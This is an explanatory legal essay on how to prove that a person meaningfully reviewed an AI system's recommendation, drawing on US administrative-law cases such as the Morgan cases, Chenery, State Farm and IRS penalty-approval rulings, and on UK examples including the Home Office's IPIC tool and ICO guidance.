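# What administrative law teaches about proving meaningful human review of AI actions

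## What has to be proved, and the legal ideas needed to follow the argument

Human review of AI actions means that a person looks at what an AI system recommends or decides and can reject it. Many laws and company policies require such review, for instance in hiring and immigration, but few specify what would prove that it took place. American courts have dealt with a similar problem since the 1930s, when people began to challenge decisions that a senior official had signed but junior staff had prepared. The resulting rules are part of administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions, and they differ on what counts as proof.

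The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which searches its records and recommends the next step in a migrant's case. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year getting documents about IPIC released. Its *Automating the hostile environment* (2024) reports that the training materials mention recommendations on bail conditions and deportation. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but they can accept one by clicking a single button, marked "accept", without giving a reason, according to Guardian reporting quoted by the immigration-law service EIN. The Home Office, however, stressed that a member of staff considers each recommendation, that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that IPIC only recommends. Its statement was reproduced by the Information Commissioner's Office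 (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in the UK. IPIC still appeared in October 2026 in the catalog of Home Office systems that Chiusi (2026) compiled in *Automated Discrimination* for the Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organization.

Suppose an official clicks "accept" on a recommendation to deport someone, and a year later the person's lawyer asks whether the official reviewed the case. The Home Office can produce a record of the click, but this proves very little because the lawyer is asking about at least five separate facts: that a person was present, had authority to refuse, saw the relevant material, considered it, and could have changed the result. Any of these can be true while another is false, and they need different evidence.

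### Five facts that can come apart

Presence is the easiest to prove, usually with a login and a timestamp. But in some decisions no person is present. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports the regulator's 2026 findings on automated hiring, cites a survey of 1,000 human-resources and recruitment professionals in the UK in which 37% automated rejections entirely. An employer cannot meet the requirement by pointing to the people who designed the scoring system. The ICO does not count them as involved in the decision, because they did their work long before any particular candidate applied.

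Authority to refuse is proved mostly by documents, such as a job description or a policy that lets the reviewer overrule the system. A reviewer may have this authority on paper but not in practice, so it helps to know whether other people in the same post have refused and whether their refusals stood. Pressure on reviewers also matters. Privacy International writes of "punishing targets" and backlogs, while the Home Office denies having targets for accepting or rejecting. Both can be right, because officials could have a target for the number of cases closed without having one for the number accepted. A target for closing cases can still push a tired official toward the quicker option.

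To prove that the reviewer saw the relevant material, an organization needs a log of the files the reviewer opened, or a statement from someone who knows. American courts sometimes ask for a statement about the file. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel*, in a 2019 case against the Department of Homeland Security, a judge had ordered government lawyers to prepare a certification, based on personal knowledge, that the documents were a complete copy of what had been before the decision-makers. Such a certification doesn't show whether anyone read the documents.

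AI summaries make this harder. Since April 2026 the Home Office has had a tool in full use that summarizes asylum interviews using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The Open Rights Group warns that such text can omit facts that bear on the decision, so an official could read a whole summary and never see a sentence from the interview that was crucial to the claim. A legal opinion that EIN reported in 2026 starts from the established rule that asylum caseworkers must consider all relevant evidence, including the applicant's own testimony. If that is the standard, a log showing that the official opened the summary does not prove that the official met it.

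It is hardest to prove that the reviewer considered the material, because that is a fact about a person's mind. In a hiring example from the ICO, a manager can see each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The manager was present, could have refused, and had access to the answers. The ICO nonetheless concludes that the manager rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections, approving them without considering whether they were right, and that the law should treat those rejections as solely automated.

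Evidence of consideration is therefore indirect. It includes the reasons the reviewer wrote about this candidate, the time the reviewer spent, and how often the reviewer disagrees with the system. None of it is conclusive, because a quick approval may mean the case was easy, and a paragraph of reasons may be boilerplate. In the hiring example, the same manager may weigh the green applications properly and dismiss the red ones without considering them, all in one afternoon. Evidence that the manager is generally conscientious therefore does not prove that the manager considered any particular candidate.

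Finally, the reviewer must have been able to change the result. This is separate from authority, since a reviewer with full permission to refuse may get the file only after the letter has gone out. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making under British data protection law, requires the human involvement to come before the organization applies the decision to the person, while a change is still possible. The relevant evidence includes when the reviewer clicked and when the payment stopped or the refusal went out. It also includes training records and caseloads, since a reviewer with a few seconds per case, or without the knowledge to spot a mistake, could not realistically have reached a different answer. Privacy International found that officials using the IPIC system have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection.

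Meaningful review is review by a person who has the authority, information, time and competence to reach a different result, and who considers the case. All five facts are required.

### What a US court does when it reviews an agency

In the United States, an agency is a government body that carries out laws passed by Congress. Agencies write detailed rules, bring enforcement cases and decide individual matters, such as who gets a benefit or a license. Someone harmed by an agency's decision can often ask a federal court to review it. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) describes the process. The court checks whether the agency stayed within the powers Congress gave it, followed the procedures the law requires, and made a reasonable decision that it adequately explained. It does not decide the matter afresh. If the explanation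 is inadequate, the court will typically cancel the decision or send it back to the agency, which may then reach the same result for better reasons.

Courts review only final agency action, which means the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. An AI recommendation will rarely qualify by itself, so challengers normally contest the approval that turned it into a decision. They must also challenge a specific action and cannot ask the court to improve a whole program. A person who suspects that officials approve thousands of recommendations a month without meaningful review still has to start from one decision that harmed them.

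The main statute in this area is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. Congress passed it after the New Deal had greatly enlarged the federal government, and it was the first attempt to standardize procedures across all agencies. To make an ordinary rule, an agency must give notice of its proposal, let the public comment, and publish a statement that justifies the final rule and answers the significant comments. The Act also sets default procedures for deciding individual cases and gives people a general right to sue over final agency action. Other statutes also govern how courts review agencies. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, has surveyed more than 650 statutory provisions on such review.

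Section 706 of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, lists six grounds on which a court must set aside an agency's decision. Lack of human review is not one of them, so a challenger has to argue one of the six, for example that the decision was arbitrary, that the agency skipped a procedure the law required, or that someone without the legal power made the decision.

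The **administrative record** is all the material that an agency's decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly, in reaching a decision. Section 706 requires courts to review "the whole record", so an agency may not hand over only the documents that help it. How far the record extends is less clear. Gavoor (2018) quotes a judge acknowledging that the Supreme Court has never defined that phrase for informal decisions, which agencies make without a trial-like hearing.

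**Contemporaneous reasons** are reasons someone wrote down when the decision was made. They matter because a court must judge an agency's action only on the grounds the agency itself gave. US courts generally refuse to uphold a decision on an after-the-fact justification, such as a reason first given after somebody has sued.

Under **arbitrary-and-capricious review**, a court checks whether an agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice rationally. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *State Farm*. An agency's decision fails this test if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of view.

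*Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, describes this last test as fairly deferential in practice, especially on technical questions. Courts apply it to the explanation for a decision and the evidence behind that explanation, so they can uphold the decision without learning whether the official who signed it had read the file. A sound explanation may have come from a member of staff or, now, from an AI system. People who disagree about how to prove human review largely disagree about how much it matters that a decision can pass this test even if the official never read the file.

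### Why agency law is useful, and where the comparison fails

The heads of large agencies cannot personally work through all the cases they are responsible for. The Social Security Administration alone receives millions of disability claims a year, and hundreds of thousands of them go to a hearing. Staff hear the witnesses, summarize the evidence and draft the decision, and a more senior official signs it. For decades, losing parties have complained that the person who signed did not really decide. The most famous examples are the *Morgan* cases, which reached the Supreme Court in the 1930s. A recent example is a dispute over humanities grants that officials terminated with the help of ChatGPT. Judges therefore have long experience with officials in the same position as someone asked to accept an AI's work. In each case the approver, the person whom law or policy makes responsible for the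 final decision, relies on work that the approver did not do and may not have checked.

Judges have also had to do this without being able to observe an official's reasoning. Arvind Salem, in The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026), observes that an official can always construct a lawful rationale for a decision that rested on something improper. Courts have therefore reviewed the procedure as a proxy for the reasoning. Salem doubts that they should accept the same proxy for AI, because they had no alternative with human officials, whereas an agency can choose not to use AI. His objection is strongest when a system decides alone. When a human must approve the decision, there is still human reasoning to assess, and the courts' existing methods are at least meant for assessing it.

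One important limit of the comparison is that agency law binds governments. The APA defines an agency as an authority of the government of the United States, so a bank or an employer that uses AI has no duty under it to produce an administrative record. Neither does the British Home Office, which is subject to British public law. Companies face other rules, such as California's privacy regulations. The National Law Review explains that these exempt a company from their duties on automated decisions only if trained people analyze the system's output together with other information and have authority to change the decision. Companies can still take tested ideas about proof from US agency law.

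The other limit is that the safeguards that apply to human staff do not apply to an AI system. If a subordinate prepared the decision, a lawyer may be able to question that person under oath about what they told their superior and why, although courts restrict such questioning. The Regulatory Review article lists further safeguards: staff swear an oath of office, civil service and whistleblower laws let them speak candidly, and transparency laws discourage them from misrepresenting their work. An AI system can produce a reason on request, but nobody can be sure that this reason led to the output. Leis (2023), in *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000*, argues for the same reason that courts cannot evaluate an AI adjudicator's reasoning as they now evaluate that of an administrative law judge, the official who hears cases inside an agency. Often the agency cannot inspect the system either,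 because the vendor's license terms keep the design and training data confidential.

This second limit affects some of the five facts more than others. The human approver can still testify about being present, having authority and reading the file. But nobody can cross-examine the model that made the recommendation, so an approver who relied on it heavily may be unable to explain the part of the decision that mattered most. However, an agency can measure a model's error rate on test cases before anyone relies on it, and engineers can describe the data they trained it on. This has persuaded some people that proof should not be sought from the reviewer.

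### Four views of what counts as proof

There are four main positions:

- A recorded approval by someone with authority is enough, because courts start from the assumption that officials did their duty properly.
- The proof lies in the written reasons and a complete record, both dating from the time of the decision, whatever went on in the official's mind.
- Courts must find out who really decided, and must look behind the signature and the paperwork when there is cause to doubt them.
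- The system should be tested instead of the reviewer, since error rates can be measured and attention cannot.

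## The view that a recorded approval is enough

On this view, an organization proves human review by showing that the right person approved the decision and left a record that others can check later, such as a signature, an initialed form or a logged click. This test is easy to apply because an auditor can compare thousands of approvals with a list of authorized staff without interviewing anyone. Approvers also know in advance what the law expects of them. Testing how carefully someone thought takes far more work, because it requires testimony, and everyone who loses a case has a reason to demand it.

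Supporters also worry that officials who expect a lawyer to ask how long they read, whose advice they took and why they ignored a memo may start to decide with those questions in mind, and that their advisers may stop writing frank memos. They compare these officials to judges, who are not called to testify about how much of a file they read. They add that whoever signs a decision takes legal responsibility for it, even if others did the work.

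Lawyers for the US government made most of these arguments in the 1930s, in a dispute over fees for selling cattle. They lost at first but won back nearly everything within five years.

### The *Morgan* cases

The Packers and Stockyards Act of 1921 allowed the Secretary of Agriculture to set maximum rates for market agencies, the firms that bought and sold livestock for others, but only after a "full hearing". In 1930 the department began an inquiry into rates at the Kansas City Stockyards. An examiner took the testimony and an Acting Secretary heard the oral argument. The Secretary did neither, but in June 1933 he signed an order reducing the rates, which stated that he had acted after "careful consideration of the entire record". The agencies sued, alleging that he had read neither the evidence nor their briefs and knew only what his employees had told him.

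In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the government told the U.S. Supreme Court that this allegation should not even go to trial. Its lawyers argued that it would be a "novel and dangerous doctrine" if people could force officials to testify merely by alleging that the officials had signed too hastily. They said the law should presume that officials are conscientious.

The Court disagreed. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes compared the Secretary's duty to a judge's and wrote, "The one who decides must hear." An examiner could still take the evidence, subordinates could sift and analyze it, and the parties could argue in writing. But the officer who made the findings had to "consider and appraise the evidence" himself. The order's statement that he had done so was not conclusive, because otherwise an official could satisfy the statute "by mere assertion". The Court sent the case back so that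 the agencies could try to prove their allegation.

The Secretary then testified with unusual candor about how he had handled a file too big to read. The U.S. Supreme Court's second main decision in the case, from 1938, recounts his testimony. The record held about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics, all collected before he took office. He dipped into it "to get its drift" and took the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument home to read. He also met several times with the department's solicitor and with officials of its Bureau of Animal Industry, which had run the case against the agencies and drafted 180 findings for him to sign. He changed a few rates and accepted the rest. When asked, he said the order was his own conclusion, then described it more exactly as his "own independent reactions" to the Bureau officials' findings. An approver who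 skims a file and then accepts an AI system's recommendation could truthfully give much the same answer.

The Court did not object to how little he had read. It assumed he had understood the evidence well enough, and it agreed with the government that a court should not "probe the mental processes of the Secretary" if he had given the hearing the law required. But it struck down the order because the agencies had never had a fair chance to answer the case against them. The Bureau had acted as prosecutor, discussed its draft findings with the Secretary in private, and let the agencies see them only when the order arrived.

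When the government asked for a rehearing, the Court refused and described the problem somewhat differently. It said the Secretary's "frank disclosure" had shown that he had not made the necessary findings from his own consideration of the evidence. The two explanations are not easy to reconcile. Either way, the Court said it had learned what actually happened from the testimony of the Secretary and his associates, and the recital in the order would have revealed none of it.

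By then a court was holding more than half a million dollars that the agencies had charged above the 1933 rates. To decide who should get the money, the Secretary reopened the proceedings and in 1939 set rates for the past years at the same level as before. The trial court let the agencies question him again, this time about how he had studied the record and consulted his subordinates. They emphasized that he had disregarded a memo from one of his own officials that was favorable to the agencies.

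In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the government objected that the trial court had made the Secretary of Agriculture testify although the record was regular on its face. This time the government won. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that "the Secretary should never have been subjected to this examination". He reasoned that questioning a judge in this way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that courts owed administrators the same respect. The Court upheld the new order, eleven years after the inquiry began.

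The 1941 decision is the best authority for the view that a recorded approval is enough, but it supports only part of that view. Frankfurter did not say that officials may sign without considering the evidence. He also looked beyond the signature to the Secretary's written findings, and concluded from them that the Secretary had weighed the changes in the market since 1933. The decision did take away the market agencies' most direct way of showing that an official had failed to consider a case.

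### The presumption of regularity

The government's argument in 1936 rested on the **presumption of regularity**, the courts' starting assumption that officials did their duty properly. If an authorized official signs an order stating that they considered the record, a court will normally believe it until the challenger produces evidence to the contrary. The best witness is usually the official, but since 1941 courts have allowed challengers to question the official about the decision only in exceptional circumstances. These are separate rules, but together they make a signature very hard to attack.

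*National Nutritional Foods Association v. Food and Drug Administration* (1974), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, shows how hard it is to contest a recorded approval. Vitamin companies challenged two sets of rules on the composition and labeling of special dietary foods. Alexander Schmidt signed both on July 25, 1973, 13 days after he became Commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The hearings had lasted almost two years and produced more than 32,000 pages of testimony. The formal objections filled another 1,000 pages, and the public had sent 20,000 letters. By the challengers' count, Schmidt also signed 14 final regulations, 13 proposed regulations and 6 notices in those 13 days.

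The Commissioner would have had to read nearly 2,500 pages a day to finish the testimony alone. The published rules nonetheless stated that he had considered the evidence and all the objections.

The companies accepted that a court could not probe Schmidt's mental processes, but they wanted to find out "whether he exercised his own mental processes at all". Judge Henry Friendly agreed that the court could take evidence on this, but refused to. In his view, Schmidt could approve the rules without reading the record, provided he had conferred with his staff and considered the summaries of the objections and the answers to them, which the FDA had printed at the front of the rules. Friendly thought Schmidt could have done that in 13 days, "although we do not envy him the task". Without "the most powerful preliminary showing to the contrary", the court had to presume that he had.

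Friendly's main reason was practical. The FDA had worked on the rules for over a decade, and Schmidt's predecessor had published near-final versions before resigning. Friendly wrote that "government would become impossible" if every new commissioner had to master every file from the beginning. He also thought the challengers had exaggerated the workload, because Schmidt claimed little or no personal role in many of the other documents he signed.

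Courts can more easily presume that an official did his duty if the duty is small, and Friendly had made it quite small by letting an approver rely on a summary and a conversation with staff. That is reasonable when the people who wrote the summary have worked on the subject for years and can answer questions about it. If an AI system wrote the summary, the approver may have nobody to ask.

Friendly also stressed that he was dealing with general rules, not a decision about one party. Most of the AI recommendations that people now approve, such as those on deportation or benefits, concern individuals. The same court was less trusting in *KFC v. NLRB*, an individual labor dispute also decided in 1974. However, the vitamin companies did get a partial win when the Second Circuit later reviewed the rules themselves and ordered the FDA to exempt fresh fruits and vegetables. Supporters of a simple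 approval test can fairly argue that judges protect people better by examining the decision than by examining the person who signed it.

### Four signatures on a $45.6 million penalty

The *Morgan* cases and the vitamin case were about statutes that required a hearing or a response to objections. A US tax provision is much closer to a modern requirement of human approval. Since 1998, it has barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from imposing most penalties unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who first decided on the penalty has "personally approved (in writing)" that decision.

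The U.S. Tax Court considered what those words require in *Computer Sciences Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025). The company had reported a capital loss of $651.2 million from a financing transaction called Project Trinity. An IRS agent, Steven Herrera, rejected the loss and proposed a 20% penalty of $45,584,000. His supervisor, Richard Guastello, approved the penalty four times in two months.

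| Date in 2017 | What Guastello signed | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|
| March 22 | The notice proposing the adjustment | Herrera sent him the draft the same day |
| April 1 | A penalty worksheet that Herrera had filled out | The company met the examiners on March 23 to argue its defense |
| April 21 | The penalty lead sheet (initials only) | Both men met the company on April 7, and it sent a further submission on April 12 |
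| May 15 | The letter that formally proposed the penalty | The IRS had not yet formally told the company that it intended to impose one |

The company admitted that the signatures were genuine and on time, but argued that "bare signatures" were not enough and that Guastello had not conducted a "meaningful review". Its main evidence was the worksheet. A taxpayer can escape this penalty by disclosing the relevant facts and having a reasonable basis for its position. One question on the worksheet was whether the company had attached either of two disclosure forms to its return. The company had used a different form, so Herrera correctly answered "No", and the instructions for that answer were to skip the question about reasonable basis. The company concluded that Guastello had signed off on a "check-the-box exercise" that kept everyone from considering its defense. It wanted a reasoned decision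 on its own facts, with a narrative explanation.

People who review AI outputs can easily end up approving the result of a procedure that never included the relevant question, with nothing on the screen to show that anything is missing.

Judge Albert Lauber rejected the argument. The statute requires the supervisor to approve personally and in writing, and Lauber found nothing in it suggesting that the supervisor must also give reasons. The company itself had defined "approve" as giving "formal or official sanction", and a signature does that. In earlier cases the Tax Court had repeatedly declined to examine "the depth or comprehensiveness of the supervisor's review" and had dismissed questions about it as irrelevant.

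He did recognize one condition that isn't in the statute's text, which is that the supervisor must give approval while still able to refuse. Appeals courts have required this because a later signature would be meaningless. So even under this very lenient test, the IRS must show that the approver could have changed the result, though not that the approver considered doing so.

The company's other hope was the Administrative Procedure Act. It asked the court to apply arbitrary-and-capricious review to Guastello's approval and set it aside. Lauber gave four reasons for refusing, any one of which would have been enough:

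- The Act's provisions on judicial review do not govern this kind of tax case, in which the Tax Court works out the correct tax and penalty for itself.
- The approval was not final agency action. The IRS could still have dropped the penalty, and its appeals office issued the final notice only in February 2021, almost four years after the first signature.
- The company already had an adequate remedy, because the Tax Court could refuse to uphold a penalty that lacked proper approval.
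- Even if the Act applied, the file showed that Guastello had engaged in reasoned decision-making. A Treasury regulation required one of the two forms, and he was entitled to follow it. His handwritten notes also recorded the company's claim that it had "flagged" the issues, and he approved the penalty again after hearing that claim.

The last of these makes the case a weaker example of the signature-only view than it first appears, because the court never had to decide whether to uphold a penalty that a supervisor had clearly approved without considering anything. Its reading of the statute implies that it would uphold one.

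The Tax Court also decides the penalty for itself, which matters even more. The company can still argue at trial that it had a reasonable basis, and that the regulation requiring the two forms is invalid. If Guastello overlooked a good defense, a judge can correct the mistake. Someone who challenges an ordinary agency decision usually doesn't get a fresh decision from a court, so the approver may be the last person who could have decided the case differently. Adopting the Tax Court's lenient approach to signatures would be risky without its power to decide the case again.

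### Penalties that no person proposed

The 1998 statute makes an exception for penalties "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), a U.S. Tax Court case also decided by Judge Lauber, an IRS program compared a Minnesota couple's tax return with information from third parties and found $1,215 in unreported unemployment benefits. The couple had also claimed an $87,648 deduction on the theory that US currency is not lawful money. The program calculated the tax they owed, added a 20% penalty and mailed them a letter. When they didn't reply, the program produced a formal notice. No human examiner looked at the penalty before the notice went out.

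Lauber held that no supervisor needed to approve the penalty. The program had applied a fixed mathematical formula, which he thought was what Congress had in mind. Congress had introduced supervisory approval to stop IRS agents from using unjustified penalties as a "bargaining chip" in settlement talks, and a computer program does not negotiate settlements. He also pointed out that the requirement would be impossible to apply, since a court would have to identify the computer's immediate supervisor.

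The court fined the couple $12,500 for frivolous arguments, but the program had made a mistake by calculating the tax without accounting for the income they had reported. After they went to court, the IRS reduced the tax from $13,832 to $12,220 and the penalty from $2,766 to $2,444. A supervisor might have missed the error too, but under the exception nobody was required to look for it.

The IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024) is a regulation that applies to penalties assessed from December 23, 2024. It defines the statute's phrase "personally approved (in writing)" to include any writing, even an electronic one, that the writer makes to signify assent. The writer needn't sign it or use particular words, as long as the circumstances show that it was meant as approval. Some commenters on the draft wanted digital signatures with software-generated timestamps. The IRS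 and the Treasury conceded that this might be best practice but declined to require it, because such formalities could allow taxpayers to escape penalties they deserved. In support, they cited a 2008 appeals decision that accepted a stamp in place of a handwritten signature.

A penalty counts as "automatically calculated" if an IRS program generates the notice that proposes it. It stops counting as automatic if the taxpayer challenges it and an employee considers the challenge before the penalty becomes final. In one of the regulation's examples, a taxpayer writes back only to ask for more time, gets it, and sends nothing further. The program issues the final notice, and no supervisor has to approve the penalty.

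One commenter argued that the IRS could avoid the approval requirement by ignoring a taxpayer's objection, because the penalty would remain automatic if no employee had considered the objection. The IRS and the Treasury answered that IRS policy already promised full and fair consideration of such evidence, and that if no individual had proposed a penalty, there was no supervisor to ask for approval. That answer is correct as a reading of the statute, but it means the taxpayer's protection depends on the agency following its own policy.

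The new definition also doesn't mention a mathematical formula, which was central to *Walquist*. It requires only that a program automatically generate the notice. Suppose the IRS used an AI system to judge whether a taxpayer had been negligent and let it send the notice. The regulation's words could arguably cover that penalty, but the reasoning in *Walquist* would fit it badly because negligence is a matter of judgment.

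### What an approval proves, and how supporters reply

A recorded approval is good evidence of who approved and when, but not of whether the approver considered the case. Guastello's first signature came the same day Herrera sent him the draft. It would look the same whether he had studied the draft for hours or signed it within a minute.

The tax exception also creates a bad incentive. An agency needs a supervisor's approval for each penalty its employees propose, but needs none if it automates the whole process. This makes sense if the only danger is an agent who bargains unfairly, but with AI the danger is usually a wrong decision, and the exception removes the safeguard from the cases no human has checked. A company that copied the rule would have a reason to take people out of its process altogether.

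Supporters answer the complaint about weak evidence by arguing that courts enforce what the statute requires. In 1936 the Supreme Court required the Secretary to consider the evidence because the livestock statute required a full hearing. The tax statute requires only approval, so the Tax Court requires only that. If Congress wants supervisors to give reasons or examine possible defenses, it can put that in the statute. This argument seems right, and people who draft AI policies should take it seriously, because a policy that requires a manager to "approve" each action of an AI system may require nothing more than a click.

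They can similarly reply that Congress chose the exception for a kind of penalty that follows from arithmetic, and that a human being is supposed to consider a taxpayer's objection. But that safeguard helps only people who understand the notice and answer it in time. The exception is also a poor model for AI systems whose outputs do not follow from a published formula, since the people affected may have no way to tell that anything went wrong.

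The presumption of regularity is harder to defend for AI approvals. It rests partly on the judgment that most officials do their jobs, so a court that trusts their signatures will usually be right. That judgment came from experience of officials who worked with human staff. Approving hundreds of AI recommendations a day, most of them correct, makes it tempting for an official to stop checking. A court or auditor could keep the presumption for ordinary decisions without extending it to approvals made at that speed.

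The argument from independence is also somewhat weaker now. The courts in the *Morgan* cases could learn how the Secretary had used the file only by asking him or his staff. Software can now record which documents an approver opened and for how long, so an auditor can learn a good deal without making anyone testify. Supporters might answer that constant monitoring would distort an official's judgment as badly as cross-examination would. It might, but many organizations already collect such logs for security and other purposes.

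Supporters have a stronger argument when they doubt that the alternatives would work better. Computer Sciences called for a narrative explanation from the supervisor. But a supervisor willing to sign without reading can also paste in a standard paragraph, or have an AI system write one that fits the case.

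## The view that written reasons and a complete record are the proof

A written reason, even if it is boilerplate, gives an outsider a basis for the decision to check, which a logged click does not. Suppose an official denies a worker unemployment benefits for quitting, but the file contains the employer's letter firing the worker. A court can see that the reason is wrong without knowing what the official was thinking.

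On this view, an organization proves human review by producing the reasons the approver gave at the time and all the material the approver had. If the reasons address the important evidence, a court accepts that the agency considered the case. If they don't, the court can set the decision aside without finding out whether the official was lazy, rushed or biased. Supporters add that having to give reasons makes officials more careful, because it is hard to explain a refusal without studying the case.

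### Four rules about reasons

The US Supreme Court set out the main rules in four decisions, starting with *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). A utility holding company was reorganizing under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and its managers bought preferred stock while the plan was pending. The SEC refused to let them exchange it for stock in the new company on the same terms as other shareholders, because it believed earlier court decisions ruled this out. The Supreme Court found that they did not. The SEC's lawyers argued that its experience with reorganizations justified the order anyway. Justice Frankfurter, who had written the 1941 *Morgan* decision, answered that the SEC had not relied on its experience when it issued the order, and that a court could judge the order only on the grounds the SEC had used.

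The SEC then reached the same result again, this time justifying it by its experience, and in 1947 the Court upheld it. *Chenery* therefore lets an agency make an unwelcome decision if it has a good reason, but the agency itself has to give that reason when it decides. The rule matters more with AI because a language model can write a replacement reason in seconds. Without *Chenery*, an agency could approve AI recommendations without reading them and generate justifications only for the few people who sued.

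*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned the record behind an agency's reasons. John Volpe, the Secretary of Transportation, had approved federal money for a six-lane highway through a park in Memphis. Congress allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, and Volpe published no findings on that question. When residents sued, the government produced affidavits, written for the lawsuit, stating that Volpe had made the decision himself and that it was supportable. Two lower courts accepted the affidavits, but the Supreme Court did not and sent the case back for review on the full record that Volpe had before him when he decided. It warned that the trial court might have to question officials, because nobody had written down findings at the time. The prospect of such questioning gives agencies a selfish motive to record their reasons promptly.

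If an approver relied on an AI system, the full record seems to include the system's recommendation, any summary it wrote, and probably the prompt. If the agency omits these, it can look as if the approver worked from the original documents. Challengers may not know what to ask for, and the government's record in the humanities grants case was incomplete.

In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed a government safety agency's decision to drop a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had learned that nearly all manufacturers would choose automatic belts that drivers could easily detach, and it doubted that these would save many lives. The Court pointed out that this was no reason to give up on airbags, which nobody has to fasten. The agency had never discussed requiring airbags alone, so it had ignored an important aspect of the problem, one of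 the four failures that make a decision arbitrary.

The fourth decision, *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), extended the ban on late reasons to senior officials. In 2017 Acting Secretary Elaine Duke had ended a program that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who came to the United States as children. Her short memo relied on the Attorney General's opinion that the program was illegal. A trial judge found the memo's explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to provide a better one. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second memo that kept the original decision and added new policy reasons.

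Justice Brett Kavanaugh would have considered the new reasons, because he thought the ban applied to lawyers' arguments and not to what an agency's own head had written. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, held that the department could either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision with new reasons, following the procedures for doing so. It could not defend the old decision with new reasons, because challengers would then have to "chase a moving target". Judged on its own, Duke's memo failed because she had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the benefits that came with it, or how far people had come to rely on the program.

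A company could copy this distinction fairly easily by having its software lock the approver's reasons at the moment of approval and date anything the approver adds later.

### Explaining the tool as well as the decision

Agencies used computer models long before language models existed, and courts have required them to explain those too. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used an economic model to help choose pollution limits for coal-fired power plants. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, accepted the model because the EPA had opened its assumptions to public comment and admitted the uncertainties. The court also insisted that responsibility for the decision stay "with the agency rather than the computer". In 2007 the same court struck down a rule that let truckers drive for 11 hours between rests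 instead of 10, partly because the agency that issued it had not explained crucial parts of its model of crash risk.

In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Jordan Ascher and John Lewis, lawyers at the policy group Governing for Impact, argue that this duty extends to language models. They think an agency that relies on a language model to write rules must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the outputs, and why it considers them reliable. Approving the output of an error-prone tool without that explanation would be arbitrary. They also connect the tool's weaknesses to *State Farm*, because a model that can't handle a long file may misstate the evidence, and a badly worded prompt may lead it to ignore an important consideration.

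Ascher and Lewis's main example is a plan by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office in the Trump administration, to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal, and Ascher and Lewis doubt that anyone can weigh a regulation in that time. But they call their analysis provisional and leave open how the duty applies when AI does less of the work, as it now does at many agencies. For example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

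In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese shows why an agency can't always satisfy the duty by reporting error rates. He asked ChatGPT where the EPA should set its limit for ozone, and it confidently recommended lowering it from 70 parts per billion to 60. Nobody can measure how often such an answer is right, because the EPA basically sets one national standard per pollutant. The only way to check the answer is to do the analysis the agency would have done anyway, comparing the health evidence and the consequences of different limits. For decisions like this one, reasons and a record are the only available test. For decisions that officials make thousands of times, such as those on benefit claims, an agency can instead compare a tool's answers with known results.

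Extending the old duty to language models seems right in principle, but not all of it will transfer. The designers of an economic model can list its assumptions and equations, but nobody can give such a list for a language model. An agency can still disclose which model it used, the exact prompts and its test results. It could write this explanation once and attach it to every decision the tool contributes to, so the explanation would not show whether the approver had thought about a particular case.

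### The studies that nobody could find

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Congress had reserved three-quarters of the grant money for repeating programs "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". HHS now required applicants to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which it defined as understanding how a healthy body works. Three days later it canceled nearly all the existing grants. In its letters, HHS said that it had reviewed "all curricular content" and believed that some of it normalized sexual activity among adolescents.

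Two counties and two nonprofit organizations sued in *Hennepin County v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). A declaration filed in the case reported that five of the seven articles HHS had cited did not exist as cited. Two seemed to be invented, and the other three had titles resembling those of articles in different journals. Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that some of the studies appeared not to exist or not to support the text, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

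He did not find that HHS had used AI, and his ruling did not depend on it. He concluded that the policy was probably arbitrary for several other reasons:

- HHS had not dealt with evidence that teaching only abstinence is ineffective.
- It had not considered how a program could prevent teenage pregnancy without discussing sex.
- It seemed to be promoting fertility and marriage, which fit poorly with what Congress had paid for.
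- It had changed its policy drastically without acknowledging the change.

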